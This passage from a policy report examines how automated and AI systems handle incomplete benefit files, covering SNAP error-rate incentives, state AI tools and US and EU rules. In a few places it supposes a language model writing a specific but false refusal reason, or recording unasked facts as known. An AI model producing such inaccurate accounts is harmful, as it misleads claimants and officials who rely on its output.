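A language model's errors can be harder to find and correct than those of a fixed rule. A fixed rule treats every file the same way, so once Australia accepted that averaging was unlawful, it could identify the debts that depended on it and refund them. A language model might assume zero income in one file and the usual wage in the next. Unless the office stores each assumption with the decision, it may never work out whom to repay. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies publish the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent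 experts can examine them. Publication would have exposed the averaging rule quickly, but a language model's prompt shows much less about how the model will handle a particular missing record.

However, unlike these older systems, a language model could search Indiana's backlog for a bank statement with the claimant's name on it, recognise that a different document proves the same fact, and write a letter that names the one payslip still missing. Those abilities could have prevented many refusals in that office.

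### US benefit offices in 2026

US states now have a strong financial reason to check SNAP cases more closely. The federal government has traditionally paid for the benefits in full, but under the 2025 One Big Beautiful Bill Act (H.R. 1), states with high payment error rates will have to pay part of the cost from October 2027. According to ABC57's *Indiana FSSA breaks down report on SNAP error rates*, the threshold is 6%, states between 6% and 8% will pay 5% of the cost, and states above that will pay more. The national rate for 2025 was 10.62%. Indiana Public Media's *Indiana SNAP payment error rate rises* (2026) reports that Indiana's rate of 9.77% could cost the state $140 million.

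The rate counts both overpayments and underpayments to people who receive SNAP. But as Route Fifty notes, citing the Brookings Institution, it doesn't count eligible people whom a state wrongly refuses. A state can therefore improve its rate by refusing more doubtful cases. In an invented example, 1,000 people apply, of whom 800 are eligible, and everyone who is paid gets the same amount:

| | Old system | New system |
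|---|---|---|
| Eligible people refused | 40 | 120 |
| Ineligible people paid | 40 | 10 |
| All wrong decisions | 80 | 130 |
| Payment error rate | 5.0% | 1.4% |

The new system makes far more mistakes, but its payment error rate is less than a third of the old system's. Federal reviewers also check a sample of refusals and terminations, but the result doesn't affect how much a state pays.

Michigan's health and human services department, a different agency from the one that ran MiDAS, has started using an AI case reader to check SNAP cases before it pays benefits. Route Fifty reports that the tool uses Google's Vertex AI platform. The department's chief operating officer told state senators in March 2026 that staff could check only a small number of cases by hand, but the tool could scan every case and flag those most likely to contain an error. The department also uses OCR to enter figures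 from documents such as payslips, and a person then verifies them. It says eligibility staff remain responsible for every decision.

The department's statements in that report include no accuracy figure for either tool. They also omit how often the case reader flags a correct case and what happens to a family's payment while someone checks the case. The same official described the flagged cases as those "most likely for fraud", but the payment error rate isn't a measure of fraud because it includes honest mistakes by claimants and staff, and MiDAS is an example of what can happen when an office confuses payment errors with fraud.

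Other states are also turning to automation. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* reports that Florida's legislature has budgeted for an AI system to check SNAP eligibility, and that New Hampshire is working with Google's Gemini on unemployment claims. Some states are introducing chatbots that answer questions about Medicaid eligibility. Advocates told Axios there was little evidence of safeguards. In 2027, SNAP and Medicaid will require more frequent proof of eligibility. Indiana's experience suggests that this will make lost and unread documents more harmful to claimants, whether or not the state uses AI.

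Pennsylvania has tried a more limited tool. Nava, a company that builds software for public services, had six weeks to help the state catch bad uploads before they reached a caseworker. Civic Tech Chat's *Six Weeks to Launch* describes the result, Document AI, which checks whether an uploaded document is legible and the right type, and extracts key fields for staff to review. Applicants can opt out of the check or submit a flagged document anyway. The tool contains no eligibility rules and does not decide who is eligible. Its code is open source, and a version adapted for a pilot in Maryland was due to expand statewide by December 2026.

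The tool's main advantage is that it identifies problems immediately. If a woman's photo of a payslip is blurred, she can take another in a few seconds while she still has the payslip in her hand. In Indiana, she might have learned of the problem only from a refusal letter. The option to proceed also matters, because some valid documents look unusual, such as a handwritten invoice from a gardener. But a document can pass both checks and still leave a gap, for example if she uploads a clear payslip for the wrong week.

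The published summary of the Civic Tech Chat interview gives no figures for the tool's accuracy or its effect on payment errors or refusals. Nava's staff warn that the tool's confidence in a reading is not the same as accuracy, which agrees with the research on confidence scores described earlier.

### The case for automation

Offices without automation also make serious errors. Before the IBM contract, Indiana's governor called the state's paper-based system the worst in America, with high error rates and very poor service. He had a political reason to exaggerate, and Wu and Meyer found that the state's SNAP error rates were only slightly above the national average. But paper files go missing, and applicants may have to take a day off work to see a caseworker who then asks for another document. IBM took on the work during a recession and severe floods, so some delays would probably have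 occurred under any system.

Overpayments also matter. According to Bridge Michigan, a later audit estimated that Michigan's unemployment agency had paid $10.2 billion to people who were ineligible or possibly ineligible, much of it during the pandemic. An agency that pays every doubtful claim wastes public money and may later demand it back from people who have spent it. Software that reads every file could find overpayments earlier, when the amounts are small and the claimant still has the evidence.

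These are good reasons to automate the search for missing facts, but they justify automating refusals less well. Most of the savings come from reading and sorting files, and a caseworker can still make the phone call.

### Testing for wrongful refusals

An office can check whether a system reduces wrongful refusals by reviewing a random sample of the cases it refused or closed for missing evidence. A caseworker obtains the missing fact, by phone if necessary, and decides each case again. The office needs to do this for cases from before and after the change. If the share of wrongful refusals falls from 5% to 3%, it would need about 1,500 cases from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Such a review is expensive, but it costs much less than a penalty of $140 million.

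Appeals are a poor way to estimate how many eligible people were refused, since many people with a good case never appeal. Reapplications are easier to count and somewhat more informative. If an office refuses someone for a missing document and approves them a month later on the same facts, they were probably eligible the first time. But counting reapplications misses eligible people who never applied again.

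A state can also introduce the system in a few randomly chosen counties first and compare them with the rest. Indiana provided such a comparison only by accident, and Wu and Meyer published their analysis more than a decade after the contract ended. Amanda Renteria, who runs the non-profit Code for America, told Axios that states should start in small counties and watch for sharp drops in eligibility. A drop should prompt an investigation, but it doesn't show by itself whether the people who left were entitled to benefits. To find out, the state would have to link its files to other records, such as tax data, as Wu and Meyer did.

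For the document checker, Nava or a state could count how many flagged documents a caseworker would have accepted, and how many applicants abandoned their application after a flag. The state could also let some randomly chosen applicants upload documents without the check, to see whether the tool reduces refusals for missing evidence.

Michigan's case reader, a tool that reads cases before payment, could also read them before refusal. It could check whether staff overlooked a document in the file or the department never sent a request. Finding these mistakes would not improve the state's payment error rate.

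## What do laws and official rules require when a file is incomplete?

US benefit law lets an agency decide on an incomplete file, but usually only after trying to complete it. This duty is older than today's AI systems and applies whether a caseworker or software makes the decision. Newer rules on AI mostly cover how developers build systems and how organisations supervise them, and contain much less about gaps in one person's file.

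### Disability claims

The Social Security Administration's *Responsibility for evidence*, a US regulation on disability benefits, requires a claimant to prove that she is disabled. But before the agency can find that she is not, it must assemble her medical history for at least the 12 months before she applied. It must also make "every reasonable effort" to help her get her doctors' records. The regulation defines this as sending a request and, if nothing arrives, following up once, 10 to 20 days after the first request. The doctor then has at least 10 more days to reply.

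If a doctor never answers, the agency therefore can't refuse the claim for lack of the doctor's records until at least 20 days after the first request. Software could enforce this by blocking a refusal until both requests have gone out and the time has passed. It wouldn't need to block approvals, because the duty applies only before a finding that someone is not disabled.

A companion regulation, the Social Security Administration's *How we consider evidence*, distinguishes insufficient evidence, which lacks something the agency needs, from inconsistent evidence, which conflicts or is ambiguous. If the agency can't reach a conclusion, it can go back to the doctor, request other existing records, pay for a medical examination, or ask the claimant or someone else. If the evidence is still insufficient, the agency decides based on the evidence it has. The claimant has the burden of proof, so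 a remaining gap often counts against her.

A fixed number of requests is easy to automate, but this is also a weakness, because software could send both requests to the fax number of a clinic that closed last year and record that the agency had done its duty. A good caseworker would find out who took over the clinic's files, which the regulation allows but doesn't clearly require.

### Food aid

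States run SNAP, the US food aid programme, under federal rules published in the eCFR. A state must give a household at least ten days to supply evidence, and must help a cooperating household get it. The state must also accept any reasonable document, so software that accepts only a payslip when an employer's letter proves the same income would break this rule.

A state can deny a household at once for refusing to cooperate, but only if the household can cooperate and clearly shows that it won't. Missing an interview isn't enough. If there is any question whether the household refused or merely failed to do something, the state must help it instead. The state also can't hold a household responsible when someone outside it, such as an employer, fails to reply. An automated system would therefore need separate codes for "refused", "has not replied" and "employer has not replied", and could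 never use "refused" on the basis of a blank field alone.

Missing evidence can still lead to a refusal after 30 days. But the state can blame the household for a delay only if it listed the evidence required, offered help, and allowed at least ten days from its first request for each missing item. If software sends the first request for a payslip on day 25, the household has until day 35, so a refusal on day 30 for lack of that payslip would be premature. The system would have to store the date of each request as well as the application date, because the ten days start with the request.

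The rules also restrict what a state can do with income data from other agencies. Wage reports count as unverified when they arrive. Before using them to cut benefits, the state must normally verify the amount, whether the household could actually use the money, and the period in which it could. Checking the period would have exposed the flaw in Australia's averaging. If a household doesn't answer a letter within ten days, the state can propose cutting its benefits. However, the household can request a hearing before the cut takes effect, and its silence doesn't count as fraud under the rule.

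A prediction can't replace this work either. Under the rules on home visits, a household doesn't lack verification just because it fits the profile of an error-prone household. A tool like Michigan's case reader can direct a caseworker to a file, but its flag doesn't show that evidence is missing.

The rules do allow one form of imputation. If an employer won't cooperate and no other source is available, the eligibility worker must estimate income from the best available information. An AI system could suggest the figure, but the state should be able to show that the other sources had failed first. The case file must contain enough detail for a reviewer to judge whether the decision was reasonable and accurate, so recording an estimate as if it came from a payslip would not meet the requirement.

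### Veterans' claims

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has a stronger duty to search. According to the eCFR's *Department of Veterans Affairs assistance in developing claims*, the VA must generally make one request and at least one follow-up for records held by private doctors, employers or state governments. For records held by a federal agency, it must keep asking until it concludes that they don't exist or that further requests would be futile.

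If the search fails, the VA has to tell the veteran which records it couldn't get, what it did to look for them and what it will do next. It must also warn that the veteran is ultimately responsible for providing the evidence. An automated system could write this notice only if it had kept a log of its searches.

The VA can decide a claim if the veteran hasn't answered its first notice within 30 days. But if the veteran provides the evidence within a year of that notice, by the proper procedure, the VA must decide the claim again. Software that closes the case after 30 days therefore has to be able to reopen it.

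The VA doesn't have to help if there is no reasonable possibility that its help would prove the claim. This resembles the test for whether a decision is determinable. Software could safely apply the VA's rule to someone who never served and so can't qualify. Letting a model predict that records nobody has seen wouldn't help would be much riskier.

Courts have enforced these duties. The Federal Circuit (2009), the appeals court that hears these cases, ruled that the VA should have obtained a veteran's service medical records before assessing how severe his psychiatric disability was. The Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims, one level below, ruled that if a veteran adequately identifies relevant records of fellow servicemembers that might support an account of a personal assault, the VA must try to get them or explain why it won't. A system that searched only the veteran's own file would not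 meet this duty.

### Records lost in the 1973 fire

In 1973, a fire at the National Personnel Records Center in Missouri destroyed millions of military records. The government had been keeping the files, and the veterans had done nothing wrong. In *Cromer v. DVA* (2006), the Federal Circuit considered whether the government should therefore lose when the missing file might have settled a claim.

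William Cromer served in the army from 1945 to 1947. In 1993 he claimed disability benefits for dementia, which he attributed to a 108°F fever after drinking contaminated milk at a training base. His medical records had probably burned. The Department of Veterans Affairs found hospital extracts in another army archive, but they showed only short stays for throat infections. Cromer argued that the court should presume the government had been negligent, and then presume that his illness was connected to his service.

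The court refused because the law puts the burden of proof on the claimant, and because Congress had created presumptions for other groups, such as veterans exposed to Agent Orange, but not for this one. Cromer had also found no case in which a court drew such an inference without bad faith or negligence.

The court pointed to two other protections. The VA's manual requires staff to help these veterans find substitute evidence and lists ten alternative sources. The board that hears appeals has a heightened duty to explain its findings when records are lost. Neither changes who has to prove the claim.

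In *Jandreau v. Nicholson* (reproduced on FindLaw), the Federal Circuit again declined to relax the standard of proof for a veteran whose records had probably burned. But it sent his case back because the lower court had wrongly required medical evidence for every diagnosis. An ordinary person can sometimes give adequate evidence of a simple condition, such as a dislocated shoulder.

An automated system that followed these rulings would respond to a destroyed record by searching the alternative sources, considering what the veteran and other witnesses remember, and writing a fuller explanation than usual. A system that gave a routine refusal because "no service medical records were found" would do none of these things. The system would first need to know that the records had burned, which "not found" doesn't show.

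### Must a refusal name the missing document?

Indiana's refusal letters gave standard reasons, such as "Failure to cooperate in verifying income". The state argued that applicants could work out the rest from a checklist they had already received, which had ticked boxes for the kinds of evidence they needed and sometimes a caseworker's notes in the margin.

The Indiana Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Perdue v. Gargano*. It held that the US Constitution's guarantee of due process entitles applicants to know the precise reason for a refusal, so that they can check whether it is correct. Giving them only information from which they might deduce the reason was "no process at all". The ACLU of Indiana, which represented the applicants, reads the ruling as requiring the state to specify which documents it thinks it didn't receive. That is a natural reading, since someone who sent five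 documents can't check a refusal that doesn't identify the missing one.

On another point, the court rejected the applicants' argument that federal law let the state deny food aid only to people who refused to cooperate, and not to those who merely failed to. The ruling is compatible with current SNAP rules, which allow immediate denial only when people refuse to cooperate, but allow later denial when evidence never arrives. The court also required the state to make reasonable accommodations for disabled applicants, though not necessarily to give each of them a caseworker.

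To comply, software needs to record which document led to a refusal and why, for example "payslip for the week of 3 March not received". A language model could easily turn that into a clear letter. But if it writes the letter without access to the reason, it may produce a specific, plausible explanation that is false. That would be worse than Indiana's vague codes because the applicant would look for the wrong document. *Perdue* is a state court decision, so it binds Indiana's agencies, but courts elsewhere can choose whether to follow it.

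### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits, those that triage emergency patients, and many medical devices. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to stand-alone systems, such as those that judge benefit claims, and a year later to systems embedded in regulated products, such as medical devices. An amending law postponed both dates shortly before the first. Leaseurope, a trade association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for embedded ones. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the December 2027 date covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain all the duties described here. Until that date, a benefits office can use a high-risk system without meeting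 these duties.

Article 10 requires developers to use training and test data that are representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. This requirement covers the data used to develop the system, not the files it later handles, so a system could decide a claim from an incomplete file without breaching Article 10.

The requirements for complete and representative data can also conflict. If a developer removes every record with a gap, the remaining data are more complete but less like the files in a real office. Article 10 also requires developers to consider the setting where people will use the system, so the better reading is probably that the data should include gaps like those in real files.

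Under Article 13, the developer's instructions must state the system's accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. They must also describe the input data where appropriate. If a developer finds that accuracy drops from 95% to 70% when income is missing, the instructions should include that drop. But Article 13 doesn't explicitly require the developer to run that test.

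Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that people can supervise it effectively. A supervisor must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and override it. This would be hard for a supervisor who didn't know that an income figure was based on only three of four payslips, but the Article doesn't specifically require the system to show which facts are missing.

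Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the organisation controls the input data, it must also ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This is the closest the Act comes to addressing an individual file. However, "representative" usually describes a dataset, and it is unclear whether ten of one claimant's twelve payslips would count as unrepresentative.

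The Act may not cover the software that reads the documents. Article 6 exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task or do preparatory work for a person's assessment, and the Act's preamble gives the example of turning unstructured data into structured data. A tool that extracts figures from payslips could qualify, even though a figure it misreads can decide a claim. The exemption doesn't apply if the system profiles people.

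The duties for medical devices could also shrink. According to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, the European Commission can now limit how the AI Act applies where a sector's own law already has similar AI requirements.

### Accuracy in data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whether or not an organisation uses AI. Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The organisation that decides how and why to use the data, usually the clinic or office, must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. Article 16 gives people the right to have incomplete data completed, taking into account what the data is used for.

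In *Nowak* (2017), a case about exam scripts, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an organisation's purpose in collecting personal data determines whether the data are accurate and complete. By that test, the file of the woman with pneumonia is incomplete for the purpose of choosing an antibiotic.

The accuracy principle is also a good argument against software that fills gaps without marking them. If nobody has asked the woman about allergies and a system writes "no known allergies", her record contains a false statement about what the clinic knows. Storing an estimated income as a declared one creates the same problem, which labelling the value as an estimate would largely solve.

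The accuracy principle is less useful when information is missing, because a blank isn't a false statement. Article 16 helps only if the person asks for the record to be completed, and someone who doesn't know that two payslips are missing has no reason to ask.

### What US regulators expect of medical software

The clearest official text on missing inputs is a guidance document, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It explains which software for health professionals falls outside US regulation of medical devices. By law, one condition is that the software is intended to let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

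To meet this condition, the FDA recommends that the output show what is known and unknown about the patient, including "missing, corrupted, or unexpected input data values". In one FDA example, a program that lists treatments for kidney failure indicates whether any expected information was missing from the record. In another, a program tracks how far patients with lung disease walk and reports the number of days without data. The FDA also advises developers to avoid overloading users and to put the information most relevant to the decision first, which supports flagging only the gaps that matter.

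The guidance covers a case very like the woman's, in which a program uses clinical guidelines to list treatment options for adults with symptoms of pneumonia. Such a program can fall outside device regulation. If it followed the FDA's recommendations, it would show her doctor that the allergy field was blank. A program that raises an alarm for possible sepsis would be a device, because the FDA thinks a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the reasoning behind the alarm.

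This gives developers a commercial reason to display gaps, since displaying them helps keep a product out of device regulation. But the recommendation isn't binding, and a developer can meet the legal condition in another way. The recommendation also doesn't apply to software that is a device, including urgent alarms, where an undisclosed gap may be most dangerous. Those products are subject to other FDA requirements that this guidance doesn't cover.

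### AI in federal agencies

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 on federal agencies' use of AI. It sets extra requirements for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect someone's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, complete an impact assessment that covers the quality of its data, and monitor the system afterwards. They must also train its operators, provide human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. The memo gave agencies a year to comply or stop using the system, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements.

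None of these requirements deals specifically with incomplete files. But the tests have to reflect what the agency expects in real use, so an agency whose files often have gaps should include such files in its tests. The memo covers the Social Security Administration and the VA, but not the state offices that run SNAP and unemployment insurance.

### Who has to comply

| Rule | Developer | Organisation using the system | Individual official |
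|---|---|---|---|
| US benefit regulations | No direct duty | Must help obtain evidence | Applies them through the agency's instructions |
| *Perdue v. Gargano* | No direct duty | Indiana must give the precise reason for a refusal | No separate duty |
| EU AI Act, from 2027 or 2028 | Data quality, instructions, design for oversight | Trained overseers, suitable input data | No separate duty, but must have authority to intervene |
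| GDPR | Only for personal data it handles | Must keep personal data accurate | Follows the organisation's instructions |
| FDA guidance | Recommendations on how to meet a binding law | None | None |
| Memorandum M-25-21 | Only through contracts | Binding on federal agencies | Must receive training |

Few of these rules address individual officials directly, so staff manuals matter a great deal. The Social Security Administration repeats the dates for requests and follow-ups in its instructions to staff. Connecticut tells its food aid workers that a missed interview is not a refusal to cooperate, and that they can't blame a household when an employer doesn't respond. If software takes over these steps, someone has to build the manual's instructions into it, because the developer may have no legal duty to know them.

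### Unknown, absent and uncounted

None of these rules sets a general requirement that AI systems distinguish something unknown from something absent. The FDA's recommendation to display missing inputs comes closest, but it works only if the software can detect that an input is missing. The emergency triage data described earlier coded both absent and unrecorded conditions as 0, so a program reading that data could not have shown which conditions were unrecorded.

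In *AZ v. Shinseki*, a veteran claimed benefits for the effects of a sexual assault during her service. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the appeals board gave her relatives' statements less weight than service records that didn't mention an assault. In 2013 the Federal Circuit held that when a veteran didn't report an assault, the lack of a service record is not relevant evidence that it never happened. Most victims in the military don't report assaults, so there is no reason to expect a record.

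The same reasoning would apply to other facts that people rarely report or staff rarely write down, but the ruling doesn't cover them. A language model that summarises a veteran's file as "no evidence of assault" could lead an official to make the error the court corrected. An accurate summary would be "The service records do not mention an assault, and the veteran says she did not report it."

The rules also don't require an organisation to report how often its system made decisions using incomplete files. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep logs and their developers to state an overall level of accuracy, but developers won't have to give separate figures for complete and incomplete files. SNAP's rules require a documented reason for each decision, but not a published count of refusals for missing evidence.

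Many offices could produce the figure from information they already need. A state that stores the date of each request for evidence can count the households it refused while evidence was outstanding, and the VA can count its notices about records it couldn't obtain. Approvals made without a requested document would be harder to count, because an office has less reason to record that the document was missing.
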